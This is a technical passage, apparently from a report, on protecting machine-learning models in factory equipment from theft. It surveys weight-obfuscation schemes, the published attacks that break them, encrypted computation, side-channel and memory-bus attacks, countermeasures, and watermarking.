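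Such a delay is acceptable for some machines. If an unprotected model takes 10 milliseconds per picture, a twentyfold slowdown raises that to 200 milliseconds. That is fast enough for a camera that inspects one part every two seconds, but a camera that inspects 20 bottles a second has only 50 milliseconds for each.

### Sending disguised weights to the accelerator

Nearly all the computation in a neural network is multiplying inputs by weights. The steps in between, such as replacing negative sums with zero, are quick, so designers often keep them in the TEE and send the multiplications to the GPU.

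Slalom, an early system of this kind, protected the customer's data but not the model. As *From Models to Services* (2026) explains, the TEE adds random numbers *R* to the input *X* and sends the sum to the GPU, which multiplies it by the weights *W*. The TEE then subtracts *RW*, which it has calculated in advance. This hides the input from the GPU but leaves the weights exposed.

Later designs disguise the weights as well. Write *W* as a matrix, a table of numbers with one column for each output of the layer. The TEE gives the accelerator a disguised matrix $O(W)$, gets back the product of *X* and $O(W)$, and applies a recovery step $\mathcal{R}$ that restores the true result:

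$$\mathcal{R}\big(X \cdot O(W)\big) = XW$$

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and the input is $X = (1, 1)$. The TEE swaps the two columns of *W*, then multiplies the new first column by 2 and the new second column by 3:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix} \quad\rightarrow\quad O(W) = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ 8 & 9 \end{pmatrix}$$

The accelerator adds up each column and returns (12, 12). The TEE then only has to divide by 2 and 3, which gives (6, 4), and swap the numbers back to get (4, 6). This is correct, since 1 + 3 = 4 and 2 + 4 = 6.

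The disguise hides less than it seems to, because swapping and scaling columns changes their positions and lengths but not their directions. The second number is twice the first in both the original column (2, 4) and the disguised column (4, 8), and three times the first in both (1, 3) and (3, 9).

This matters when the builder made the model by fine-tuning a public one, because fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly. Suppose the corresponding columns of the public model are (1.1, 2.9) and (2.1, 3.9). Their ratios are about 2.6 and 1.9, so a thief would match them with (3, 9) and (4, 8). The disguised column (3, 9) is 3.06 times as long as its public counterpart. Dividing it by 3.06 gives (0.98, 2.94), which is closer to the true column (1, 3) than the public model was. The same calculation for the other column gives (1.98, 3.96), where the true column is (2, 4). Real columns have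 hundreds of entries, so unrelated columns point in such different directions that a thief rarely confuses them.

### Four cheap disguises and an expensive one

*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the disguises in seven published schemes are built from four operations. The table gives the number of multiplications or divisions the TEE needs to undo each operation for one input vector to a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs. Multiplying the vector by the layer's weights directly takes 589,824 multiplications.

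| Disguise | What the accelerator receives | How the TEE undoes it | Operations in the TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | $W\Pi$: columns in a secret order | Puts the outputs back in order | 0 |
| Scaling | $WD$: each column times a secret factor | Divides each output by its factor | 768 |
| Sparse mask | $W + S$: random numbers added to a few weights | Subtracts $XS$ | 5,898 if 1% of weights are masked |
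| Low-rank mask | $W + AB^\top$: a mask made from two narrow matrices | Subtracts $(XA)B^\top$ | 3,072 at rank 2 |
| Full random mask | $W + M$: an independent random number added to every weight | Subtracts $XM$ | 589,824 |

The rank of a mask is the number of independent directions it contains. At rank 1, every column gets some multiple of the same list of numbers, and at rank 2, a mixture of two such lists.

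A full random mask is the safe choice because it has no pattern that a thief could use. But to undo it, the TEE must multiply the input by *M*, which is as large as *W*, so it could just as well multiply by *W* itself and not use the accelerator. It cannot calculate *XM* in advance because the next input is not yet available. The four low-computation disguises save work because they have a simple structure, which a thief can exploit.

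### How ArrowCloak failed

ArrowCloak, a scheme from 2025, was a response to an attack that matched columns by direction. Before shuffling the columns, ArrowCloak scales each one and adds a multiple of a secret vector *v*, which is the same for the whole layer. In the small example, if *v* is (5, 1) and the TEE adds it once to (4, 8) and twice to (3, 9), the results are (9, 9) and (13, 11). Neither has the same ratio as an original column.

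Liu, Ouyang and colleagues broke the scheme in August 2026 in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*. The masks push hundreds of columns along the same line, so that line stands out in the disguised matrix, and a standard calculation called singular value decomposition finds it. The thief then ignores everything along this line in both the disguised matrix and the public model. Each column has 768 numbers, so this leaves 767 directions, which is plenty for matching. Finally, the thief estimates each column's scale and its share of the mask, and reverses both.

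The attack needs no queries and no training data. Across six combinations of model and task, it placed 99.92% to 100% of the columns correctly. Three rebuilt classifiers matched the originals' answers on 94.4% to 99.5% of test inputs. The attack took 11.5 seconds on the language model BERT.

ArrowCloak's designers argued that breaking it would be as hard as solving "learning with errors", a problem that many modern ciphers rely on for their security. To prove this, they would have to show that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve learning with errors. According to Liu and colleagues, the designers only rewrote ArrowCloak in the notation of that problem, which does not prove the claim.

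The obvious fix is to use a mask of higher rank. Liu and colleagues tried this on a version of BERT that classifies text as positive or negative, so random guessing would match the original model's output about half the time.

| Rank of the mask | Rebuilt model agrees with the original | TEE's work to remove the mask, compared with doing all the multiplications itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 0.2% |
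| 64 | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.0% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.4% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.1% | 100% |

When the mask is strong enough that a thief can only guess, the TEE does as much arithmetic as it would without an accelerator. This comparison uses operation counts rather than measured times, but it makes an efficient fix of this kind unlikely.

### Collapse: breaking all four disguises together

In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues presented Collapse, an attack on every combination of the four cheap disguises. They first proved that any such combination, however long, can take the form

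$$O(W) = (W + S + L)\,D\,\Pi$$

where *S* is a sparse mask, *L* a low-rank mask, *D* the scaling and Π the permutation. An attack on this form therefore covers all the combinations.

Many schemes change their secret numbers every few rounds so that a thief cannot gather evidence about any one set. In the tested setting, the low-rank mask, scaling and permutation change while the sparse mask stays the same. In the Collapse attack, which exploits these changes, a thief who owns the device records several disguised versions of the same weights and proceeds in three stages.

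In the first stage, the thief works out which columns in two versions correspond. The thief takes a group of columns from each version and counts the independent directions in the two groups combined. With groups of 32 columns and masks of rank 2, the count is 32 + 2 + 2 = 36 if both groups hold the same original columns. It rises by one for each column in the first group that has no match in the second. The thief swaps columns one at a time and recounts until all of them are matched.

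The second stage removes the low-rank mask by comparing four versions. Different blocks of columns have different weights but the same few mask directions, so whatever the blocks have in common must be the mask.

In the third stage, the thief uses the public base model to put the columns in their original order, estimate their lengths and spot the weights that the sparse mask changed. The thief then fine-tunes the result on examples labelled by querying the device, at most 1% as many as in the original training set.

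Zhou and colleagues tested the attack on two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, on BERT and on the image classifier ViT. The table shows percentage accuracy with all four disguises in use. In every column, the thief has the same small set of examples for fine-tuning.

| Model and task | Starting from the public model | Starting from the disguised weights | Collapse | Starting from the undisguised weights |
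|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, photographs in 100 classes | 68.4 | 0.9 | 90.6 | 90.4 |
| BERT-Base, whether one sentence follows from another | 45.8 | 32.0 | 83.7 | 84.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, positive or negative text | 51.2 | 47.1 | 92.4 | 94.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, whether a sentence answers a question | 67.6 | 48.4 | 92.3 | 93.8 |
| Average of all ten tests | 62.5 | 39.7 | 90.0 | 91.1 |

The disguised weights are useless as they stand, and they are a worse starting point than the public model. After Collapse, they are nearly as good as the original weights. The gap is never much more than two percentage points, though each result comes from a single run.

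Changing the secret numbers more often can help the thief, because each change provides another version to compare. Encryption keys differ in this respect, since changing them frequently limits the damage.

Zhou and colleagues also propose a repair that mixes columns instead of just moving and scaling them. Each disguised column is a sum of two scaled originals, so its direction matches neither, and the repair mixes rows in the same way. Against Collapse, it reduced the thief's average accuracy to 62.2%, about what the public model alone would give. Some information may still get through, since the smaller Qwen model reached 66.9% when classifying texts as positive or negative, compared with 51.2% without the disguised weights. Like ArrowCloak, the repair withstood the attack it was designed to stop, but Zhou and colleagues tested no other attack, did not adapt Collapse to the new disguise,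 and do not claim that the repair is secure in general.

### Models without a public ancestor

In the August attack and the last stage of Collapse, matching fails if the thief doesn't have the public model from which the builder started. Liu and colleagues tried a public model with the same structure as the original, GPT-2, but with separately trained weights. Only 0.09% of the columns ended up in the right place, and the rebuilt model did hardly better than guessing.

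If a builder trains a model from scratch, a thief has no public model to compare it with. This is true of the tool-wear model, because nobody has published a network for those 20 sensor readings, but that model fits entirely inside the TEE and needs no disguise. The models too large for a TEE are mostly image and language models. Developers often fine-tune these from public models because they lack the data to train from scratch, so the models that need this protection often don't have it. A builder with several hundred thousand pictures of its own could train an inspection model from scratch, partly to deny a thief this comparison.

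Some attacks remain possible even then. The first two stages of Collapse do not use a public model. They give the thief columns that point in the right directions, but the order and scales of the columns are unknown and any sparse mask is still in place.

A design can also reveal the order and the scales. In many split designs, the TEE recovers a layer's output, applies the quick step and sends the result to the accelerator as the next layer's input. If the TEE does not mask this input, the thief sees both the disguised and the true output. In the small example, the input (1, 1) produces the disguised output (12, 12) and the true output (4, 6), while the input (1, 0) produces (4, 3) and (1, 2). The first disguised number is twice the second true number in both cases (12 and 6, then 4 and 2), so it must come from the second column multiplied by 2. Mao and colleagues warn that a thief can use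 such exposed outputs to set up equations and solve for the weights, and this works on any model, whatever its origin.

Masking the inputs prevents this only if the random numbers are fresh each time. Preparing them takes time and memory, so some designs make each new mask by combining numbers from a fixed set. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) presents an attack on such a design. After finding a way to cancel the masks, the thief sends one query for each input position, with a 1 in that position and zeros elsewhere, to see where the TEE moves the 1. This reveals the secret order of one layer, and the thief repeats the process on each following layer to recover all the weights.

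### Amulet and MirageNet

Disguising each layer separately is also slow, because data must pass between the TEE and the GPU at every layer. In a prototype built by Zhou and colleagues, one of BERT's 12 blocks took about 0.9 seconds with either their repair or ArrowCloak. The GPU computed for around 5 milliseconds of that time, and the rest was mainly spent transferring data and removing disguises. At that rate, the whole model would take about 11 seconds. The prototype used Python and a slow connection between the TEE and the GPU, so a finished product should be much faster, but it would need to be over a hundred times faster to keep up with ten decisions a second.

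Amulet, the system by Mao and colleagues, needs only two exchanges per answer, one at the start and one at the end. It uses full random matrices as masks and avoids the cost of removing them by letting neighbouring layers cancel each other's masks. Take the earlier weights *W* and multiply them by a secret matrix *Q*:

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad WQ = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 5 \\ 7 & 11 \end{pmatrix}$$

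For the input (1, 1), the accelerator calculates (10, 16) instead of (4, 6). It stores the next layer's weights *V* as $Q^{-1}V$, where $Q^{-1}$ undoes *Q*. Multiplying (10, 16) by $Q^{-1}$ gives (4, 6), so the next layer produces the right result although neither $Q^{-1}$ nor (4, 6) appears on its own. The full scheme also masks *V* on its other side and hides the inputs with another random matrix.

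The quick steps between the layers complicate this, because replacing negative numbers with zero only works on unmixed numbers. Amulet therefore converts the random mask into a secret reordering, hidden among additional numbers, applies the step, and then converts the reordering back into a mask. This takes several extra matrix multiplications, all on the GPU.

On a laptop with SGX, Amulet took between 2.8 and 4.8 times as long as the unprotected model on the same GPU, and it did not change the models' classifications. The disguised model needs more storage, from 27% more for ResNet-34 to 204% more for ResNet-152. The TEE must also prepare new random numbers for every answer, which takes 6 milliseconds for ResNet-18 and about 0.7 seconds for BERT. Mao and colleagues suggest doing this while the device is idle, but a production line that runs around the clock may have no idle time. An inspection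 camera on such a line could still use ResNet-18, but a larger network of BERT's type might be too slow.

Mao and colleagues also give a proof that the disguised weights contain no information about the originals. That claim cannot hold for every matrix, because multiplying by invertible matrices such as *Q* preserves rank, so if *W* has rank 1, its disguised version does too. Knowing the rank would probably reveal little about a typical trained layer, but ArrowCloak is a reason to wait for outsiders to try to break the scheme before relying on the proof.

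*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) describes ConvShatter, a scheme for convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights, called kernels, across a picture. ConvShatter subtracts a random mixture of extra kernels from each original kernel, adds decoys and shuffles them all. The GPU computes with all the kernels, and the TEE discards the decoys' results and combines the rest. The system processed about 71% as many pictures per second as a TEE and GPU working together without this disguise, compared with 56% for an older scheme, GroupCover. These figures are not directly comparable with Amulet's, which use an unprotected GPU as the baseline.

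The paper is an unfinished draft. The abstract still contains a note to replace the 16% reduction in overhead with a concrete value, and the throughput table covers only one small network. The published algorithm may also be vulnerable because it subtracts the same mixture from every kernel in a layer, so the mixture cancels out when a thief subtracts one disguised kernel from another. The thief could then compare these differences with those in a public model, much as Liu and colleagues exploited ArrowCloak's shared vector. Zheng and colleagues' tests do not include such an attack.

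### Accelerators with their own protection

Disguises are unnecessary if the accelerator itself is protected. NVIDIA's Hopper data-centre GPUs can work as part of a TEE and exchange encrypted data with the main processor. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that this adds less than 7% to the running time of a language model with 8 billion weights and close to zero for one with 70 billion. Most of the extra time is spent encrypting data in transit, so the percentage is lower when the GPU does more computing for each piece of data. A small inspection model that does little computing on a 5-megabyte picture could therefore take over 7% longer.

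Very few industrial devices contain such a chip. Liu and colleagues note that mature support is largely limited to NVIDIA's recent server hardware. A factory could put a protected server on its premises and connect its cameras to it over the local network. The process data would stay on site, and the builder's model would run at nearly full speed. But the customer would own the server and could open it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that TEEs are not designed to be secure against physical attackers, so cloud providers have to guard the hardware. In a factory, the builder would have to rely on the customer to guard it, even though the customer is the party it wants to keep from accessing the model.

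### Computing on encrypted data

Cryptography can also protect a model without trusted hardware. In homomorphic encryption, a computer calculates with encrypted numbers and gets an encrypted result, which only the holder of the key can read. The builder could install the linear wear model from earlier, $y = 3F + 0.5T + 12$, with 3, 0.5 and 12 encrypted. For a force of 2 kilonewtons at 40 degrees, the machine would multiply and add to get an encrypted 38, without decrypting the weights.

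However, the machine needs the answer, 38, in decrypted form and has no key. If the builder gives it the key, the owner can decrypt the weights as well. If the key stays on the builder's server, the machine has to send every answer there for decryption and stops when the connection fails. A TEE in the machine could hold the key, but a TEE that can do this could run a small model by itself.

Homomorphic encryption makes more sense when the model stays unencrypted on the builder's server and the customer sends encrypted sensor data and decrypts the answers. The builder never sees the customer's process data, which removes one of the main objections to keeping models on a server. However, the builder also cannot inspect the queries for signs of extraction.

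In secure multi-party computation, two or more parties each hold part of every secret number. A weight of 3, for example, could be split into 10 for the machine and −7 for the builder's server. For a force of 2, the machine calculates 10 × 2 = 20 and the server calculates −7 × 2 = −14, which add up to 6, the same as 3 × 2. Real protocols choose the parts so that neither reveals anything alone, and they can split the sensor readings in the same way. The server has to take part in every answer, because a customer who held both parts could add them to recover the weight.

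Both methods are slow. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite a survey that rates encryption methods of this kind as very secure but computationally demanding. Another survey they describe found that microcontrollers struggle even with TLS encryption, which needs far less computation. Replacing negative numbers with zero is a particular problem because it is neither an addition nor a multiplication. Homomorphic schemes have to approximate it or use extra steps that require a lot of computation, and in many multi-party protocols the parties have to exchange messages each time.

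The tool-wear model makes ten decisions a second, so encryption, computation and communication would all have to fit into 100 milliseconds. Communication alone can use up that time. If one exchange of messages with the server takes 20 milliseconds, five exchanges take all 100. ResNet-18 replaces negative numbers with zero at 17 points, so with one exchange at each point, it would spend 340 milliseconds waiting for messages, and faster chips would not shorten that wait.

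A monthly maintenance forecast has no such limit. If the calculation normally takes a second and encryption makes it 1,000 times slower, the result arrives after about 17 minutes. A customer who refuses to send readable data might well accept that delay.

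## Reading a model from the chip that runs it

A TEE stops other software from reading the weights, but the chip still draws current while it computes. The current depends slightly on the numbers the chip processes, so a thief with a probe beside it can learn the weights without reading memory or breaking encryption. Cryptographers showed in the 1990s that such side channels could reveal the secret keys in smart cards, and researchers now use the same methods on neural networks.

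### Why power use depends on the weights

A chip stores numbers as bits. Changing a bit from 0 to 1 or back takes far more energy than leaving it alone. When the processor multiplies a weight by an input and stores the product in a register set to zero, the energy it uses rises with the number of ones in the product. Storing 3 × 5 = 15, which is 1111 in binary, flips four bits, but storing 3 × 11 = 33, which is 100001, flips only two. Engineers call the number of ones in a value its Hamming weight, and the number of bits that differ between two values their Hamming distance.

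A thief who chooses the inputs can guess a weight *w*, predict the number of flipped bits $h_i(w)$ for each input, and compare the predictions with the measured power $p_i$. The usual yardstick is the correlation

$$r(w) = \frac{\sum_i \big(h_i(w)-\bar h(w)\big)\big(p_i-\bar p\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_i \big(h_i(w)-\bar h(w)\big)^2\;\sum_i \big(p_i-\bar p\big)^2}}$$

where a bar marks an average. It is 1 when prediction and measurement rise and fall together exactly, and near 0 when they are unrelated.

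Suppose the secret weight is either 3 or 5, and the thief measures the power for five inputs, in arbitrary units.

| Input | Measured power | Bits flipped if the weight is 3 | Bits flipped if the weight is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.3 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 13.8 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 13.1 | 3 | 3 |
| 11 | 11.9 | 2 | 5 |
| 13 | 13.9 | 4 | 2 |

The correlation is 0.98 for a weight of 3 and −0.94 for a weight of 5, so 3 fits much better than 5. A weight of 6 would fit as well as 3, because doubling a binary number only adds a zero at the end. The next multiplication usually shows whether the weight is 3 or 6, because the processor adds each new product to a running sum, and the two weights lead to different sums.

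The running sum also lets the thief find the weights one at a time. Once the thief knows the first weight, they can calculate the sum so far and guess the second weight. A unit with 20 weights of 8 bits each takes 20 × 256 = 5,120 guesses this way. Guessing all 20 together would mean trying $256^{20}$ combinations, a number with 49 digits.

Real measurements also include the power used by everything else on the chip, so the correlation for the right weight may be only 0.005. With *N* measurements, chance alone produces correlations of about $1/\sqrt{N}$. That is 0.01 for 10,000 measurements, enough to hide the correlation for the right weight, and 0.0005 for 4 million, small enough for it to stand out. Halving the correlation quadruples the number of measurements a thief needs.

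### Structure leaks first

A model's structure is easier to obtain than its weights, because each type of layer keeps the chip busy for a different length of time and in a different pattern. According to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025), simple inspection of a power recording can reveal where one layer ends and the next begins, while recovering weights takes statistical analysis.

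*TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) reports the most complete result on edge hardware. The researchers attacked Google's Edge TPU, a chip that runs neural networks in small devices, using an electromagnetic probe on a motorised table, an oscilloscope and equipment that starts each recording at the right moment. The attack did not require knowledge of the chip's internal design, which Google does not publish.

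The attack considers 5,528 combinations of settings for each layer, including its type, size and activation function. It runs a test model with each combination on the same kind of chip, records the emissions, and picks the combination whose recording correlates best with the victim's. It then fixes that layer and moves on to the next. Going layer by layer is essential because testing just two layers together would mean trying about 31 million combinations.

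Kurian and colleagues tested 18 published models with 28 to 242 layers. They recovered every setting in 14 of them, and the average accuracy was 99.91%. The mistakes were small, such as identifying a layer of 965 units as having 963. Each candidate needed only one recording, but a layer took about three hours in total, so a 28-layer model takes three and a half days.

The 99.91% figure does not cover how the layers are connected. In many modern networks, a layer combines the results of two earlier ones, and the emissions do not show which layer the second result came from. The researchers could sometimes identify that layer by setting weights in the victim model to zero, which an outsider could do only with a further attack. For the accuracy tests, they assumed that the thief guesses these connections correctly.

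Structure matters most as preparation, because the attacks on weights assume that the thief already knows it.

### Recovering weights

Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, recovered weights of EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier with millions of parameters, from two of Nvidia's Jetson boards. These are small computers with a GPU that developers use in cameras, robots and drones. The researchers used an oscilloscope, a probe and a second board of the same type, on which they learned when each weight affects the signal the probe picks up.

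| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the weights | 16-bit fractions | 8-bit integers |
| Measurements needed, at most | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to record them | 10 days | 1 day |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564, from two layers | 316, from one layer |
| Computing time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

The researchers recovered well under 1% of the model. Recovering a million weights at six minutes each would take more than 11 years on one computer, though a thief could divide the work among many. The Orin Nano also usually adds four products in one step, so each guess must cover four weights, and there are 4.3 billion possible combinations instead of 256. On a separate network with a single layer, the researchers avoided this problem by choosing inputs in which three of the four numbers were zero.

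Doing many calculations at once generally makes a chip harder to attack, because the other calculations add noise to the one a thief is trying to read. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) describes an attack on another accelerator that worked only for filters with one input and one output channel. Even a filter with two was more complicated to attack.

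*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) showed that this parallelism can partly help a thief. A GPU processes calculations in groups of 32, so the researchers predicted the power use of a whole group instead of a single calculation. They also combined the leakage from the many moments at which a network uses the same weight. With these methods, they were the first to extract weights from Tensor Cores, the part of an Nvidia GPU that performs most of the calculations in large networks. The target was again an Orin Nano, running a small two-layer network. In exploratory tests on a desktop GPU running a language model, they detected leakage from 100 centimetres away, through glass.

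A thief can sometimes copy a model by extracting only some of its weights from the chip. *Kraken* points out that a common way of fine-tuning a public model changes only a small subset of the weights. If an inspection camera runs such a model, the thief needs to extract only the changed weights and can download the rest.

### Why a model is harder to read than a key

Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) report in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* that no one has yet recovered every layer of a realistic trained model from an edge device. To find out why, they simulated a thief who learns exactly how many bits flip at every step. The table gives the number of noise-free measurements this thief needs to make a copy as accurate as the original. The first row gives the number needed to recover a key of the standard cipher AES.

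| Target | Layers | Weights | Measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES key | – | 16 bytes | Fewer than 10 |
| Small image classifier | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

Exact recovery is harder still. For the small classifier, 150,000 measurements were not enough to get every weight right.

One reason is rounding. Between 8 and 16, the 16-bit fractions these networks use are about 0.008 apart. If the running sum is 8, adding 0.001 or 0.002 gives 8 in both cases, so two different weights produce the same bits. In a cipher, by contrast, every bit of the key changes the result. Rounding also limits the damage from a wrong guess, so a copy with many slightly wrong weights can still work well.

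Depth is the other obstacle. A classifier gradually discards everything about a picture except what it needs to name the object, so the numbers in later layers vary less, and many are always zero. Correlation depends on variation, so deeper layers take more measurements to read. In VGG-11, the simulated thief needed 500 measurements for the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. This contradicts the expectation in *BarraCUDA* that attacking more layers would not take more measurements. That paper tested only the first two layers, and used random weights instead of trained ones, so the newer result is better evidence on this point.

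Noise makes a model harder to recover. When Qaiss and colleagues added as much noise as *BarraCUDA* reported on real hardware, recovering even the first layer took more than ten million measurements. A thief can still use a partial result by keeping the recovered layers and training the rest. The more layers the simulated thief had recovered, the fewer labelled pictures this training required.

The tool-wear model lacks most of these defences. It has only two layers of weights, and if they are 8-bit integers, the sums are exact. Qaiss and colleagues also found that genuine inputs work much better than random ones, and a workshop's normal cutting produces plenty of genuine inputs. At ten decisions a second, 3 million measurements would take three and a half days, and 1,472 weights at five minutes each would add five days of computing. These figures come from a different chip, so they are only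 a rough guide. A simple controller that does one multiplication at a time would probably be easier to read than a GPU.

### Tapping the memory of a TEE

Besides exploiting side channels, an attacker with physical access to a server can threaten a TEE by tapping the memory bus, the exposed wires that carry data between the processor and separate memory modules. The processor encrypts the data before sending them, so a wiretap should record only meaningless bytes.

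In the poster *TEE.fail* (2026), Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe a device they built that sits between a memory module and its socket and records the traffic. Earlier work had estimated that such equipment would cost about $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts. The attack works because current Intel and AMD server chips encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produce the same encrypted bytes. An observer who sees the same bytes twice at one address knows that the program stored the same value there twice. By matching such repetitions while the processor signed an attestation, the researchers worked out the secret signing key.

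This key is more useful to a thief than the contents of the memory because it lets them forge an attestation for a program running outside any TEE. The builder's server will then send the model's decryption key to that program. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated such forgeries on working systems. They also passed the attestation check for Nvidia's protected GPUs while running the workload without protection.

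The Hacker News (2025) reported the TEE.fail attack weeks after the release of two others, WireTap and Battering RAM, which tapped older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail works on the current DDR5.

The manufacturers do not plan to fix this. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD confirms the attack but rules out mitigations because physical attacks are "out of scope" for its TEE. Intel does not intend to issue any either, according to SC Media, and has indicated that a software update could not change the encryption in existing chips. Intel had adopted deterministic encryption to protect up to a terabyte of memory, while its older design for personal computers protected only 512 megabytes. Nvidia responded similarly to *BarraCUDA*, acknowledging the findings and advising users to prevent physical access.

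That advice makes sense in a data centre but not in a factory, where the customer guarding the machine is the one the builder wants to keep out. Chuang and colleagues report that some operators now check that a TEE is in a trusted data centre, or accept only specific processors known to be in safe places. Neither check helps a machine builder, whose processors are all in customers' buildings.

The tested chips are server processors, so the attack directly threatens a protected server on a factory's premises but gives little evidence about whether the controller in a milling machine is vulnerable. A builder can also keep a small model off the memory bus. The tool-wear model takes up 6 kilobytes and fits in the internal memory of many processors, where its weights never cross an exposed wire. An attacker could still try to read the model from the chip's power use and radio emissions.

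### Masking, shuffling and noise

Masking splits each secret value into random shares, as in multi-party computation, but one chip holds all the shares. Suppose the processor calculates with 8-bit numbers, which start again at 0 after 255. It can split the weight 3 into a random 200 and a matching 59, since 200 + 59 = 259, which wraps around to 3. For an input of 7, it multiplies each share separately and gets 120 and 157 after wrapping. These add up to 277, which wraps to 21, the same as 3 × 7. The processor draws new shares for every calculation, so the power used by either multiplication does not correlate with the weight. A thief must combine measurements of both shares, which requires many more measurements.

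With two shares, the processor must do twice as many multiplications. Replacing negative sums with zero is again the harder step, because neither share shows whether the total is negative. Designers have built special circuits for this step, but a builder cannot add them to a finished chip. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite a survey that found masking too demanding for microcontrollers, the small processors in many sensors.

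Shuffling changes the order of the calculations at random. If the processor works through the tool-wear model's 64 units in a new order each time, a given moment belongs to the thief's target unit in only one run in 64, on average. The correlation falls by a factor of 64, and the number of measurements needed rises by a factor of 64² = 4,096. A thief who adds up the signal from all 64 moments needs only about 64 times as many measurements, but that still turns 3 million into 192 million, which would take seven months at ten a second. Shuffling adds little overhead on a processor that works through the units in sequence, but it does not suit chips that calculate many units at once.

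Designers can also shield the chip or add noise to hide its signal. By the same square rule, cutting the correlation to a tenth raises the number of measurements needed a hundredfold. *BarraCUDA* suggests another low-overhead measure for 16-bit models. If the running sum starts with the unit's secret offset instead of zero, the thief must guess the offset and the first weight together, which raises the number of combinations from about 65,000 to 4.3 billion.

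For chips that a builder cannot modify, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, in *No TPU Left Behind*, propose building in a defence during training. They train several versions of each layer that do the same job with different weights, and the device picks one version of each at random for every answer. They measured the overhead on the Edge TPU.

| Model | Protected layers | Versions | Time per answer | File size | Accuracy, in percentage points |
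|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Both | 2 | 3.4 times | 2.3 times | +0.6 |
| Handwritten digits | Both | 8 | 5.1 times | 4.3 times | −0.5 |
| Small photographs | All six | 2 | 2.6 times | 2.1 times | −0.5 |
| EfficientNet | First two | 3 | 3.2 times | 1.04 times | −0.3 |

The Edge TPU cannot execute "if" instructions, so for image-processing layers it has to compute every version and multiply the unwanted results by zero. For EfficientNet, this raised the time per picture from 19.5 to 62 milliseconds, making the protected model too slow for the bottle-inspection camera, which has a limit of 50 milliseconds.

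The benefit varied by layer. The researchers measured leakage with a statistical score that compares recordings made with a fixed input and with random ones. Engineers usually take a score above 4.5 as a sign of leakage. Two versions reduced the score for the digit model's second layer from 312 to 101, but for its first layer only from 155 to 152. The score grows with the square root of the number of measurements, so a thief would need about ten times as many measurements to see the same leakage in the second layer, but hardly any more in the first.

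With eight versions trained to differ strongly, most of the second layer scored below 4.5, and the first layer peaked at 42. But this test used 20,000 recordings instead of 100,000, which alone would more than halve the score. The researchers attribute the first layer's leakage to the inputs, which their method does not protect. The score does not measure how many weights a thief would recover, and the researchers did not try to extract any.

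### From the laboratory to the factory

The published attacks took place under favourable conditions. The researchers removed cooling parts to get closer to the chip, knew or controlled the inputs, and could run their own models on identical hardware. The owner of a milling machine can arrange much of this, for example by buying a second controller, but not all of it. The control program may average and rescale the sensor readings before they reach the model, and a thief who does not know the exact numbers that go into a multiplication cannot predict its power use. Secure boot may also prevent the thief from running test models on the controller. If other programs share the GPU, they add noise to the measurements.

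The defences have had even less testing in practice. In the 71 papers that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed, about half of the defences concern the theft of intellectual property, but only about a quarter of the attacks do. A defence that nobody outside its design team has attacked may be as weak as the low-overhead methods of disguising weights sent to a GPU.

A builder therefore has little reason to add masking while the weights are stored unencrypted in ordinary memory, since a thief who can copy them in an afternoon will not spend weeks recovering them with an oscilloscope. Side channels become the more likely route once a TEE protects the memory. Even then, a workshop that only needs a working tool-wear model can train a surrogate on its own logs without opening the control cabinet.

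## Marking a model so that a copy can be recognised

None of these protections is certain to work, so a builder may also want to recognise its model in someone else's product. This can provide evidence after a theft but does not prevent one, although the risk of discovery may deter a rival that has to sell its machines openly.

A watermark is a testable mark that the owner puts into a model, usually by training. A fingerprint is a test that identifies copies by traits the model already has. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, point out that a watermark therefore reduces the model's accuracy somewhat, while a fingerprint does not. The owner also has to add a watermark before the theft, but can work out a fingerprint later from any version it has kept.

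The builder can use a fingerprint, or the same mark in all 2,000 machines, to find out whether a suspect model derives from its own. To find out which customer's machine the copy came from, it has to mark every machine differently, which takes at least 11 bits per mark, since $2^{11} = 2{,}048$. The builder cannot use a fingerprint to tell customers apart while all the machines contain the same weights.

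### Marks in the weights

In 2017, Uchida and colleagues published an early scheme that hides a string of bits in a network's weights. In a simple version, the owner secretly picks a plus or minus sign for every weight in a layer and adds up the signed weights. A positive sum stands for 1 and a negative sum for 0, and each further bit uses a new set of signs.

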